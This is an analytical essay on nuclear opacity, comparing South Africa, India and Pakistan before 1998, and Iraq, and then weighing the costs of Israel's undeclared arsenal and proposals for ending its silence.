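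South Africa's planners had in mind an overwhelming attack by Soviet-backed forces from the north, where Cuban troops had been in Angola since 1975. Officials who worked on the programme later insisted that they never meant to use the weapons in battle, which they thought would have been suicidal. They wanted to influence Western governments. A government that would risk nothing for white-ruled South Africa might still step in to prevent the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic strategy, because the state uses its weapons to get another state to intervene. Israel's arsenal may have had a similar effect on Washington in 1973, but probably by accident.

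*South Africa Nuclear Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists six finished weapons and a seventh under construction. All were gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another. The design is crude and wastes uranium, but the Americans trusted it enough to drop one on Hiroshima without testing it first. A design that didn't need a test suited South Africa, which was holding nuclear tests in reserve as a signal. Arming a bomb required four codes, three held by different senior officials and the fourth known only to the head of government.

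South Africa came closest to leaving the first phase in 1987 and 1988, when its troops were fighting Cuban and Angolan forces in southern Angola. A team returned to the Kalahari site, built a large shed over one of the shafts and checked that the shaft was still usable. Satellites could have seen the work. In August 1988 Pik Botha, the foreign minister, said that South Africa could make a nuclear weapon if it wanted to. That December, Cuba agreed to leave Angola and South Africa agreed to give up Namibia. Both sides had good reasons to end an expensive war, and nobody has shown that the work at the site sped up the talks.

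The emergency never came, so the strategy was never really tested. In 1977, the one time foreign governments thought South Africa was about to explode a bomb, they made it stop and offered it no protection. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo that November, though mainly because of apartheid. The comparison is a little unfair, because no army was advancing on Pretoria. Still, the plan depended on Washington responding to nuclear blackmail by helping the blackmailer, when it could have isolated South Africa further. The South Africans had at least worked out beforehand how to reveal a hidden weapon in stages, which Dayan had to improvise on the second day of a war.

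F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ended the programme. The Cubans were leaving, Soviet power was collapsing, and the bombs were keeping South Africa from restoring normal relations with other countries. His government dismantled them in secret and joined the NPT in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. According to South African History Online, it hoped at first never to admit that the programme had existed, but growing international scrutiny made that position untenable. Opacity had allowed the government to dismantle the bombs before acknowledging them, and on 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built a limited nuclear deterrent and then destroyed it.

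### India and Pakistan before the tests of 1998

India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974 and did not test again for 24 years. Pakistan responded by building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from a company in the Netherlands, ran the plant. By the mid-1980s each government suspected that the other had nuclear weapons or could quickly assemble them. Neither acknowledged having this capability, and neither seems to have had weapons it could use reliably at short notice.

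Pakistan also had American aid to protect. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, it could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. Pakistan was the main route for American arms to the fighters resisting the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, so Reagan and then Bush signed the certificate despite mounting evidence. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to sign, and the aid stopped.

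In the winter of 1986–87 India held an enormous military exercise, Brasstacks, in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared the exercise was cover for an invasion and moved its armoured reserves to where they could threaten Indian Punjab, where there was already a Sikh insurgency. India rushed troops to the border in January. On 4 February the two governments agreed to begin pulling back.

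On 28 January, with the crisis near its peak, Khan told the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar that Pakistan had the bomb and would use it if the country's existence was threatened. This was a good hint because Khan was in a position to know, he was speaking to an Indian, and he later disowned the interview, which allowed Reagan to go on certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device. But *The Observer* of London did not print the interview until 1 March, almost four weeks after the agreement to withdraw. Unless a private warning reached Delhi sooner, as some writers suspect, Khan's remarks came too late to influence the outcome, though they may have influenced what the Indians assumed in the next crisis.

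That crisis came in the spring of 1990, after an uprising had broken out in Indian-ruled Kashmir. Pakistan was supporting the rebels, and the two armies were again watching each other's movements with alarm. In May Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals to urge restraint, and the tension eased. Three years later Seymour Hersh, the journalist behind the story of Israeli nuclear blackmail in 1973, wrote that Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons for use during the crisis.

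The political scientist Devin Hagerty found little evidence to support Hersh's account, though he agrees that a war was possible. His book *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that deterrence held in both crises while both arsenals were opaque. He relies on existential deterrence, the idea that leaders hold back because somebody might use nuclear weapons against them, regardless of what anyone has announced about numbers, doctrine or red lines. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by 1971. Once each suspected the other of having the bomb, they went through two serious crises without fighting a fourth war, though they skirmished on a remote glacier.

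Neither country attacked the other's nuclear plants, either. Many theorists had feared that new nuclear states would be under great pressure to strike first in a crisis, because each would expect the other to do the same. Hagerty thinks the South Asian record does not support this fear. Opacity may have helped. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper notes that writers often call the signalling of 1987 and 1990 latent or non-weaponised deterrence. A country that keeps its weapons in pieces at secret locations leaves no bombers on a runway for its enemy to destroy in a surprise attack.

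Hagerty was optimistic about the period after 1998, when India and Pakistan were both openly armed. Sagan (2001), a political scientist at Stanford University, argues against such optimism, which he finds especially common among analysts in the two countries.

Two crises are too few to settle the question. The pessimists say that nuclear weapons in such hands make a disaster more likely, not that every crisis will end in one. Even if each crisis had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, which would be terrifyingly high, both would still pass safely 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

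It is also unclear whether either government wanted a war that the other's bomb could have prevented. Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister in 1987, probably did not. P. N. Hoon, the general who led India's Western Command, later claimed that Brasstacks was really a plan to start a war with Pakistan and that Gandhi had not known this. If Hoon was right, Gandhi's surprise at the plan may explain why there was no war better than a Pakistani bomb does. In 1990 India had a weak minority government and an uprising to put down, which were reasons enough to avoid a war.

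Preventive attack is a more worrying problem. Indian planners had considered bombing Kahuta in the early 1980s, when Pakistan's programme was well known but unfinished. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, which suggests that they considered such attacks possible.

The suspected weapons may also have mattered in 1990 by drawing in the United States. Gates went to the region partly because American officials feared that a war over Kashmir could turn nuclear. Pakistan's bomb would then have restrained India by way of the United States, which is close to the effect South Africa was hoping for.

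India ended its opacity in May 1998 by testing five devices, and Pakistan followed within weeks. A new Indian government ordered the tests because it wanted the status of a declared nuclear power, not because Pakistan had stopped believing in India's bomb. The next year, Pakistan sent soldiers to Kargil. The Carnegie Endowment paper credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war since 1998. But it also finds that India widened and intensified its responses to terrorism over three crises between 2016 and 2025, and that Pakistan hit back harder in 2019 and 2025.

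The opaque years were therefore, if anything, quieter than the open ones. Opacity may not be the reason, since the growth of militant attacks on India explains much of the difference. But clearly, declaring the weapons did not make India and Pakistan more careful with each other. Hagerty is probably right that the suspected bombs made both governments more cautious, though the evidence is about as thin as it is for Egypt in 1973.

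### Iraq and the weapons it no longer had

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and questioned the country's captured leaders. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of its report on what Saddam wanted, finds that Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks of these weapons by the mid-1990s. Saddam had been slow to give them up because he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's offensives in the war of 1980–88 and that his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. In March 1991 his helicopters also dropped bombs filled with sarin, a nerve agent, on Shia rebels around Karbala, though most of the bombs probably failed to work properly.

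The ceasefire that ended the Gulf War required Iraq to disarm under UN inspection, and the UN would not lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports until it had. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam had to prove that the weapons were gone to escape the sanctions, but he needed the proof to stay incomplete to keep Iran cautious, and he never solved this problem. He compared the inspections to a warrior's blow to the wrist, which can disable a strong arm, because they would show his enemies where he was weak.

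Saddam said much the same after his capture. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) describes the 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations that FBI agent George Piro and his colleagues held with him between February and June 2004. According to Piro's notes from 11 June, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, the Iranian threat was "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return. He worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States might do.

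The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study for the American military, seemed to confirm this account. It drew on interviews with dozens of captured leaders and hundreds of thousands of Iraqi documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. Baliga and Sjöström cite one of the project's findings as an example of deterrence by doubt. When Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, someone suggested removing all doubt about it. He refused because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

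Historians who have worked in the captured archives mostly reject the idea of a deliberate bluff. In *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Helfont (2023) points out that Iraq had spent a decade telling the world that it had no such weapons. Scholars have found no strategy of "deterrence by doubt" in millions of pages of Iraqi records. An Iraqi general coined the phrase after the war and later backed away from it, saying that Western press reports had influenced him. At a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his officials that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

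*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on the same records, argues that Saddam didn't prove he had disarmed because he was afraid of what the Americans would do with the truth about his past programmes. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. After that it tried to admit only what the inspectors already knew. Saddam's advisers feared that each new confession would provoke more punishment and embarrass France and Russia, which were more willing to ease the sanctions.

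In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's weapons chief and son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials rushed to hand over what he might reveal. They put boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The inspectors learned that Iraq had prepared biological weapons on a larger scale than they had suspected, so they trusted it less. Iraq faced what Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the "cheater's dilemma", in which both further revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely.

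The inspectors also wanted access to the Special Security Organization, which had hidden weapons after the Gulf War but whose main job was protecting Saddam from coups. Helfont, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, explains that American intelligence had penetrated the inspection programme while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, so letting the inspectors in would have been dangerous for him even if there were no weapons left to find. By 1997 he also had little to gain from cooperating. In March of that year Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed.

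The recordings are better evidence than the interviews, because Saddam made them for his own use and a prisoner has reasons to shape his story. The Iraq Survey Group warns that many detainees were protecting themselves. It also reports that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, even with close associates. Most likely, Iran was one reason he was in no hurry to end the doubt about his weapons, but he did not create that doubt to frighten Iran.

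Unlike Israel, which will not deny having the bomb, Iraq denied having weapons of mass destruction. The denial was by then more or less true, but hardly anyone believed it.

Doubt about Iraq's weapons did not obviously restrain Iran. In April 2001, after smaller attacks in 1994 and 1999, Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base in Iraq belonging to an Iranian opposition group, the Mujahedin-e Khalq. Iran never invaded, but Iraqi leaders thought its army was not ready to, and they expected to notice any large mobilisation in time. Within Iraq, Saddam's security services are enough to explain why there was no further revolt like that of 1991.

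In Washington, doubt about whether Iraq had such weapons helped make the case for war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders feared that Saddam might give weapons to terrorists, which is the danger posed by the "crazy" leader in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Iraq had also lied to inspectors before, so when they found nothing, many officials concluded that it had hidden the weapons well.

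In November 2002 Saddam let the inspectors back in, and he soon ordered his officials to cooperate fully. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left the following March. The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* recounts how the Americans intercepted Iraqi orders to remove all traces of past weapons programmes and took them for another trick. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented intercepts of this kind to the UN in February 2003. According to Helfont, Iraqi records show that the officials worried that inspectors would find residue from a programme that had ended long before.

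American certainty made some Iraqis doubt what they knew. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him, because he could not otherwise explain why Bush was so sure. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that Saddam's earlier boasting had led many of his generals to expect a secret weapon. When Saddam told them in December 2002 that there was none, morale fell rapidly.

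American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 even though they expected chemical attacks and carried protective suits, so the suspected weapons did not deter them. Chemical weapons could do far less harm than nuclear ones to an army with that equipment. American officials worried most about an Iraqi nuclear bomb and thought Iraq did not have one yet, which was an argument for attacking soon.

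Historians disagree about how much the doubt mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the administration might have found another reason to invade. But the doubt gave it its public reason, and it would have had much more trouble justifying an attack on a country that had proved it was disarmed.

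South Africa had also destroyed its weapons in secret, and the inspectors who came afterwards accepted its account. They could check the operating records of its enrichment plant, while Iraq could not provide comparable records for the weapons it had destroyed. It also helped that no great power was trying to overthrow de Klerk.

### What separates success from failure

Four conditions seem to matter for opacity to work: a real capability behind the suspicion, an audience that draws the intended conclusion, another that does not respond by attacking, and a powerful state willing to ignore the weapon. These conditions come from only a handful of cases, so they are better treated as a checklist than as a general rule.

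| State | What it had | Whom it wanted to influence | How others reacted | Did a great power look away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Bombs | Its Arab enemies, later Iran | American pressure until 1969 | Yes |
| South Africa | Six bombs | Western governments | Pressure and isolation | No |
| Pakistan before 1998 | Probably the parts for a few bombs | India | India considered bombing Kahuta | Until 1990 |
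| Iraq from the mid-1990s | No significant stocks | Iran and rebels at home, if anyone | Invasion | No |

Suspicion alone may be enough to deter in a quiet period, even if the weapon doesn't exist. But a state with real weapons has more options if suspicion stops deterring. South Africa could have told the Americans about its bombs and then tested one. Saddam had no weapons to reveal when an invasion became likely, and by then he could not prove that he had none. The capability can be modest, as Pakistan's was in 1987.

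Opacity also requires each audience to draw the conclusion the state intends, which is harder when two audiences are meant to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Pakistan wanted India to believe it had a bomb and Washington to be able to say it didn't. If Saddam was bluffing, he wanted much the same from Iran and Washington. Pakistan succeeded for several years because the Americans needed its help in Afghanistan and preferred not to look closely. They had no such reason to believe Saddam's denials.

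The second audience is most likely to attack before the weapon is finished. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that if they went home and reported that his country already had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us". North Korea waited until 2006 to test a bomb. No one attacked Dimona or Kahuta while Israel and Pakistan were developing their weapons, but Israeli bombers destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

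A powerful friend is the least essential of the four. South Africa kept its bombs for a decade without one, and Pakistan kept its programme after American aid stopped. Such a friend mostly makes opacity easier to maintain by holding back sanctions and awkward questions. Not having one becomes fatal when the most powerful state is the one that wants to attack, as happened to Iraq in 2003.

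## What does opacity cost, and who pays?

The benefits of Israel's nuclear opacity are probably all smaller than they sound. Supporters expect it to give Israel most of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without the trouble an announcement would cause. Israel's neighbours have less reason to build their own bombs. Governments that support the Non-Proliferation Treaty can avoid an open quarrel with Israel, and American presidents can keep sending it aid despite laws against helping countries that trade in nuclear technology.

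In the Center for Public Integrity's *The 47-year-old nuclear elephant in the room* (2014), Gary Samore, President Obama's chief adviser on non-proliferation until 2013, gave the usual American view that an Israeli declaration would look provocative and could spur Arab states and Iran to make weapons. "So we like calculated ambiguity," he said. *Israel has nukes. It's time to admit it* (Burr, Lawless and Sokolski, 2024) calls for an end to the silence, but concedes that it may have made sense during the Cold War, when an announcement could have goaded the Soviet Union into sharing nuclear weapons with Egypt or Syria.

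Several of Israel's neighbours tried to get the bomb even though Israel never announced that it had one. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies writes in the Stimson Center's *How Israel’s Nuclear Monopoly Affects Proliferation in the Middle East* that balancing Israel was a prime motive for Egypt in the 1960s, Libya from the 1980s and Syria early this century. Saddam Hussein also had Israel in mind when he started Iraq's programme in the 1970s. None of them succeeded, but they might have tried harder if Israel had announced its weapon, so silence probably reduced the pressure to arm without removing it.

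Israel has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not violate the treaty by having nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so Israel could join only by disarming, as South Africa did. As long as Israel stays silent about its weapons, the treaty's members can avoid saying how they would respond to them. A paper from INSS, an Israeli security research institute, calls the policy a "diplomatic fiction": the world's decision-makers assume that Israel has the weapons, but the official position still carries weight in treaties and peace talks. Not every country accepts this. Before the treaty's 1995 extension, Egypt threatened to obstruct it to put pressure on Israel.

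### Would an admission end American aid?

Some critics say that only silence keeps American aid to Israel legal. The Libertarian Institute's *Will Congress Expose Israel’s 60-Year Nuclear Secret?* (2026) describes one of the relevant laws, the Glenn amendment, as a ban on aid to undeclared nuclear states outside the treaty. It also cites an estimate that Israel has received about $234 billion in inflation-adjusted military aid since those laws took effect.

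The law is narrower than that. Under the U.S. Code, the Symington amendment of 1976 stops most aid to a country if the president determines that it has delivered or received uranium-enrichment technology without international safeguards since 4 August 1977. The Glenn amendment of 1977 covers trade in reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also cuts off aid to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that receives or explodes a nuclear device. Neither law cuts off aid to a country for admitting to a bomb, or even for having one. France agreed to supply Israel's reprocessing plant in 1957, 20 years before the cut-off date. The Pressler amendment made aid depend on not having a bomb, but it applied only to Pakistan.

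An announcement could still cause legal trouble, because Congress would want to know what Israel had imported since 1977. If any of those imports violated the Symington amendment, the president could waive it only by certifying "reliable assurances" that Israel would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, which would be hard to do just after Israel had announced that it had them.

A nuclear test would be much worse. President Clinton imposed Glenn sanctions on India two days after it tested in May 1998, and on Pakistan before the end of the month (Hathaway 2000, *Confrontation and Retreat*). Congress let him waive many of them later that year, though not the ban on military aid, and in 1999 it let him waive them all. It could do the same for Israel. According to the Office of Rep. Castro, 30 members who want Washington to speak openly about Israel's arsenal have offered to help write an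 exemption if one is needed.

The aid laws therefore give Israel a strong reason not to test a weapon but a fairly weak reason not to admit to having one. These laws may soon matter less. CNN reports that in November 2026 President Trump said the United States might end its nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel because Israel no longer needed it.

### Enemies have to guess where the red line is

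A government that does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons cannot say when it would use them. *Why the Israeli Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity is Harmful*, published by the British disarmament think tank BASIC, points out that Israel also cannot announce any limits on the use of nuclear weapons.

In 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal*, Trump administration officials feared that Israel's threshold for using nuclear weapons was lower than they had thought. They often discussed what Israel would do if missiles overwhelmed its air defences and killed an unusually large number of civilians. Iranian missiles had already got through those defences in March and hit the towns of Dimona and Arad.

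An enemy that underestimates the chance of a nuclear reply could bring on a disaster. Suppose it expects to gain 20 from a mass missile attack, would lose 1,000 in a nuclear reply, and puts the chance of that reply at 1%. Its expected loss is 10, less than its gain, so it attacks. If the real chance is 5%, its expected loss is 50, and a convincing warning would have stopped it.

But by the same arithmetic, silence can also help deterrence. If the real chance is 1% and the enemy fears 5%, an honest statement would remove a fear that was protecting Israel. Saddam thought in 1978 that deploying Arab armies might be enough to bring a nuclear threat, and Israel had no reason to correct him. Vagueness helps against nervous enemies but hurts against bold ones, and Israel cannot choose which kind it will face. Israel could also acknowledge its weapons and stay vague about when it would use them,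 as the United States does.

No enemy has yet provoked a nuclear strike by mistake. If one did, most of the dead would be civilians who had no say in the attack.

### Allies have to guess too

An ally can sometimes pass on a private warning about a red line, but only if it knows where the line is. On 4 May 2026, members of Congress who doubted that Washington knew this wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, led the group. Avner Cohen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that nobody had dared to do such a thing before.

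They asked what weapons Israel had, and whether it had told American officials of any doctrine, red lines or thresholds for nuclear use in the war with Iran. They asked whether Israel had given assurances that it would not use the weapons, and whether there were signs that it had planned to. They also asked what might lead Israel to consider a nuclear strike, such as further attacks on Dimona or military setbacks, and what the United States would do then. The State Department's top arms control official had declined at a hearing in March to describe Israel's nuclear capability, so they asked which rule prevented him and asked Rubio to rescind it.

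The State Department's written reply told them to ask the Israeli government. Castro called this reply bizarre in *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, then put the question to Rubio in person at a House hearing on 3 June. Rubio said "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. He added that Israel had never acknowledged this and that American officials did not discuss it that way either, "as a feature of our foreign policy". Jewish Insider's *Rubio defends Israeli operations in Lebanon, despite Trump-Netanyahu spat* (2026) reports that Rubio thought the department might be able to say more in a closed session.

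This was unusually frank for an American secretary of state, but it answered none of the questions about thresholds, assurances or contingency plans.

Burr and his co-authors argue that the silence also hampers planning. In January 2024 a research centre that one of them directs ran a war game in which Israel fired 51 nuclear weapons at Iran in two strikes and Iran fired one back. None of the players could confidently say how much of Iran's nuclear programme would survive, or whether the United States, Russia or China would join in. Burr and his colleagues want American and Israeli officials to study such questions together, but say the American rule against acknowledging Israel's weapons makes this impossible.

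"Impossible" is probably too strong, because officials can plan in secret for things they may not discuss in public. But the silence has at times affected secret work too. A former intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity that a highly classified survey of foreign nuclear weapons programmes he read in the 1990s left out Israel. He complained, and eventually got a brief mention added.

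If Israel acknowledged its arsenal, American officials could talk and write freely about it, but they would still not know what might make Israel use it. Israel could tell them that privately without announcing anything. Judging by their unease in 2026, it has not told them enough.

The rule has also hurt individual Americans. In 2013 James Doyle, an analyst at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, published an article on the failures of deterrence that mentioned Iraq's attack on Israel in 1991. Three secrecy specialists at the laboratory found nothing classified in it. More senior officials overruled them, cut Doyle's pay and had his home computer searched. The laboratory dismissed him the following year, but says the dismissal had nothing to do with the article. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, was certain that officials classified the article because of its reference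 to Israel.

### What Israelis may not discuss

In Israel the penalties have been heavier. Mordechai Vanunu, who gave the Dimona photographs to a British newspaper, served all 18 years of his sentence, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities restricted his travel and his contact with foreign journalists, and arrested him several times for breaking the restrictions. In a 2014 email, he told the Center for Public Integrity to write again when he was "free, out of Israel".

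Opacity does not fully explain Vanunu's imprisonment, since most nuclear states would jail a technician who photographed a weapons plant for a newspaper. Cohen's treatment is a better example of the harm opacity does, because he is a historian. According to The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?*, the Israeli authorities threatened to arrest him after his first book for allegedly publishing secret material, though he has since settled the matter with them.

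Israel's censors let newspapers publish plenty of information about the country's nuclear arsenal, as long as they attribute it to foreign sources. But it is hard for Israelis to hold ministers to account for weapons that the government does not acknowledge. Yeshayahu Leibowitz, a prominent Israeli intellectual, complained in the 1960s that the censor, whose job was to keep secrets from the enemy, had begun to protect the government from its own people.

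Cohen developed this argument in his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret*. He argues that citizens of a democracy have a right to know about and influence their government's gravest decisions, and that Israelis have given up that right by accepting opacity. He also objects that responsibility for the weapons lies outside the normal branches of government, so it is unclear who is in charge of them. *Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* likewise calls damage to democracy and political control the policy's main side effect.

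The 1973 war gives some reason to take the point about control seriously. More than 50 years later, Israelis cannot find out from their government whether Dayan readied nuclear delivery systems on his own authority, or whether a defence minister could do so today.

The Israeli public's consent to opacity is weak, because people have heard little open debate and so have had little chance to change their minds. Defenders of the policy can answer that Israelis have accepted it, and Israel's leaders have certainly agreed on it for half a century. Cohen himself says that the public "prefers not to think about it". Israel could allow more debate without acknowledging the weapon. As a first step, Cohen would relax press censorship but keep the ban on official acknowledgement.

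Every new Israeli government must now prepare a written national security strategy within 150 days, according to the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute. This may make more ministers think about what the nuclear weapons are for, but the strategy's nuclear sections will probably stay at the highest level of secrecy.

### A reactor that outsiders cannot check

The reactor at Dimona is about 60 years old and has never been under international inspection. It is about 20 miles west of the Dead Sea, with Jordan on the far shore, so people who don't vote in Israeli elections would share the risk of a serious accident. The letter of May 2026 included a question about how much radiation further strikes on Dimona might expose Americans in the region to. The Iranian missiles of that March released no radiation, but they hit the towns rather than the reactor.

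Opacity only partly explains this, because treaty inspectors look for missing plutonium, not cracking pipes. International safety reviews are separate and voluntary. Israel admits to operating the reactor, so in principle it could invite a review without discussing weapons.

In practice, a proper safety review needs the reactor's operating record, which would also reveal how much plutonium the reactor has made. Israeli engineers have every reason to look after a reactor in their own country, and they may be doing it well, but neighbouring countries have to take this on trust.

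### The charge of a double standard

American officials speak openly about the nuclear weapons of Britain, France, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, but a rule bars them from doing the same about Israel's. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East, was so wary of this rule that he called Israel's warheads "kumquats" throughout a 2014 article. He wrote that other countries would be skeptical of whatever Washington said about nuclear weapons as long as it said nothing about Israel's.

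This affects arms control. Saif (2014), an Egyptian contributor to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* debate, explains that Egypt will not join a regional ban on chemical weapons until Israel renounces its nuclear ones. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the silence helps Israel direct attention to its neighbours' nuclear activities instead.

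A defender can correctly say that the cases differ in law, because Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted its duties while Israel never did. But to Iran's government, Israel's treatment must look like a reward for staying out of the treaty.

A better reply is that acknowledging the arsenal would not remove the double standard. The United States would still tolerate Israel's weapons, but openly, which CNN suggests could damage American credibility even more. After India declared its weapons, Congress gave it a special exemption from American non-proliferation law. Other countries mainly object that Israel has the bomb and nobody makes it give the bomb up, and an announcement would not change that.

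### Proposals for ending it

Shai Feldman, an Israeli strategist, made an early case for an open deterrent in 1982. The land Israel captured in 1967 gave it room to absorb an invasion. Feldman argued that if an openly declared arsenal could protect Israel instead, it could safely give the land back. Dayan had argued in the 1970s that relying on nuclear weapons would be cheaper than matching Arab armies tank for tank. Yuval Ne'eman, the physicist who was Dayan's liaison with the Americans in 1973, rejected both ideas because he thought nothing could replace a strong conventional army, whatever the borders.

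Later wars mostly support Ne'eman. Britain and India had declared their nuclear weapons and still needed soldiers to retake the Falklands and Kargil. But Feldman was mainly worried about an invasion that would destroy Israel, which is the attack nuclear weapons most plausibly deter. His plan did at least offer the return of occupied land, a large benefit, in exchange for ending the silence, but the Israeli government never adopted it.

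Louis René Beres, an American scholar who led a study of Israel's strategy for Prime Minister Ariel Sharon, wants a smaller change that he calls selective nuclear disclosure. Israel would gradually reveal some facts about its nuclear forces and doctrine to convince enemies that it was able and willing to use those forces. Beres (2026), in *How Israel’s Shift from ‘Deliberate Ambiguity’ to ‘Selective Disclosure’*, connects this to escalation dominance, the ability to outmatch an enemy at each higher level of violence. In JNS's *Iran’s nuclear proxies vs. Israel’s nuclear ambiguity*, he doubts that disclosure would end Iran's hostility and accepts that Israel might still have to strike first.

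Disclosure would probably have changed little in 2024, since Iran's leaders presumably had little doubt about Israel's arsenal when they attacked. Details of the arsenal would matter more if Iran had nuclear weapons and might be tempted to destroy Israel's in a surprise attack, because Israel would then want Iran to know that some would survive.

Zeev Maoz, an Israeli political scientist, doubts that the arsenal has served Israel. He argued in 2003 that there was no direct proof that it had deterred a collective Arab attack, and no evidence that it had affected Arab war plans or made Arab governments readier to negotiate. He also thought it might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to acquire chemical weapons and missiles. Dayan had hoped the arsenal would save Israel money, but it had not, since Israel was still spending almost 10% of its national income on defence. Maoz proposed that Israel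 give up its nuclear weapons as part of a regional ban on all weapons of mass destruction.

Beres and Maoz debated the proposal in *Correspondence* (2004). Beres objected that Israel's enemies still wanted to destroy it and that nobody could reliably verify a ban. In The Jewish Press (2004), he pointed to Iran, which had been pursuing nuclear weapons while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Maoz replied that Arab governments had kept their agreements with Israel. Egypt, for example, did not abandon its peace treaty when Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982.

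Maoz wrote before scholars could study Saddam's captured records. They show that Saddam took the Israeli bomb into account when he thought about war, which counts against Maoz's argument. But they also show that Saddam wanted a bomb of his own because Israel had one, which supports Maoz's suspicion that the arsenal led to the spread of the weapons it was meant to protect Israel from.

Cohen wants Israel to keep its weapons and gradually acknowledge them, in consultation with the United States. He accepts that opacity was useful for a long time but thinks it is now out of date. If Iran got the bomb, he thinks Israel "would have to declare its capability" to strengthen deterrence. Sweet writes in *Israel Nuclear Legitimation* that Cohen also hopes openness would make the arsenal legitimate.

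Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, answered Cohen in *Amimut* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). He thought a declaration could add little to deterrence, since hardly anyone doubts that Israel has the weapons, and that it would give Iran more freedom of manoeuvre and make Israel easier to isolate. He found Cohen's argument about democracy much stronger, but not strong enough to justify the risk.

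Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, gave CNN a similar warning in November 2026. He said that if Israel announced it was a nuclear power, other countries in the region might come under more pressure to follow, and that a "runaway nuclear arms race" would be bad for the United States. In Israel, Emily Landau has defended low-profile deterrence as an insurance policy against any enemy that threatens the state's existence. Saif replies that Israel does not face such a threat. Even if he is right, Israel could reasonably want insurance against a future threat, but it gets that insurance from having the weapons, not from keeping quiet about them.

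### What would settle the argument

The disagreement is partly about values, because no document can show how much democratic control a country should give up for safety. But much of it depends on what other governments believed and did.

| Position | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman: declare the weapons and return the land | An open arsenal can replace territory as protection against invasion | Records of an enemy who dropped plans to invade because of a declared arsenal |
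| Beres: disclose selectively | Enemies attack because they misjudge Israel's forces or its will | Iranian records of such a mistake before the attacks of 2024 |
| Maoz: disarm within a regional ban | The weapons prevented little, and others would comply | Egyptian and Syrian war plans that ignored the bomb, and inspections that could catch cheating |
| Cohen: acknowledge gradually | Openness would improve oversight without provoking neighbours | Better oversight and no new weapons programmes after small steps |
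| Krepon and Kroenig: keep silent | Neighbours respond to an announcement, not just to the weapons | Records of a government that held back because Israel had not declared |

Kroenig's warning is the most important of these to check, because a regional arms race would outweigh most of the harms of silence. In 1979 the CIA accidentally released its judgement that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. Vanunu's photographs followed in 1986, and Ehud Olmert's remark on German television in 2006. No government is known to have started a weapons programme because of any of these disclosures. But Israel could disown all three, so they do not show how its neighbours would react to a formal announcement.

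Saudi Arabia is the country to watch for signs of an arms race. Mohammed bin Salman, its crown prince, said in 2023 that if Iran developed a nuclear weapon, "we will have to get one", though he presumably believed that Israel had had the bomb for decades. This suggests that an Iranian bomb would do more to start an arms race than an Israeli announcement would, although an announcement could make it harder for him to keep ignoring Israel's arsenal.

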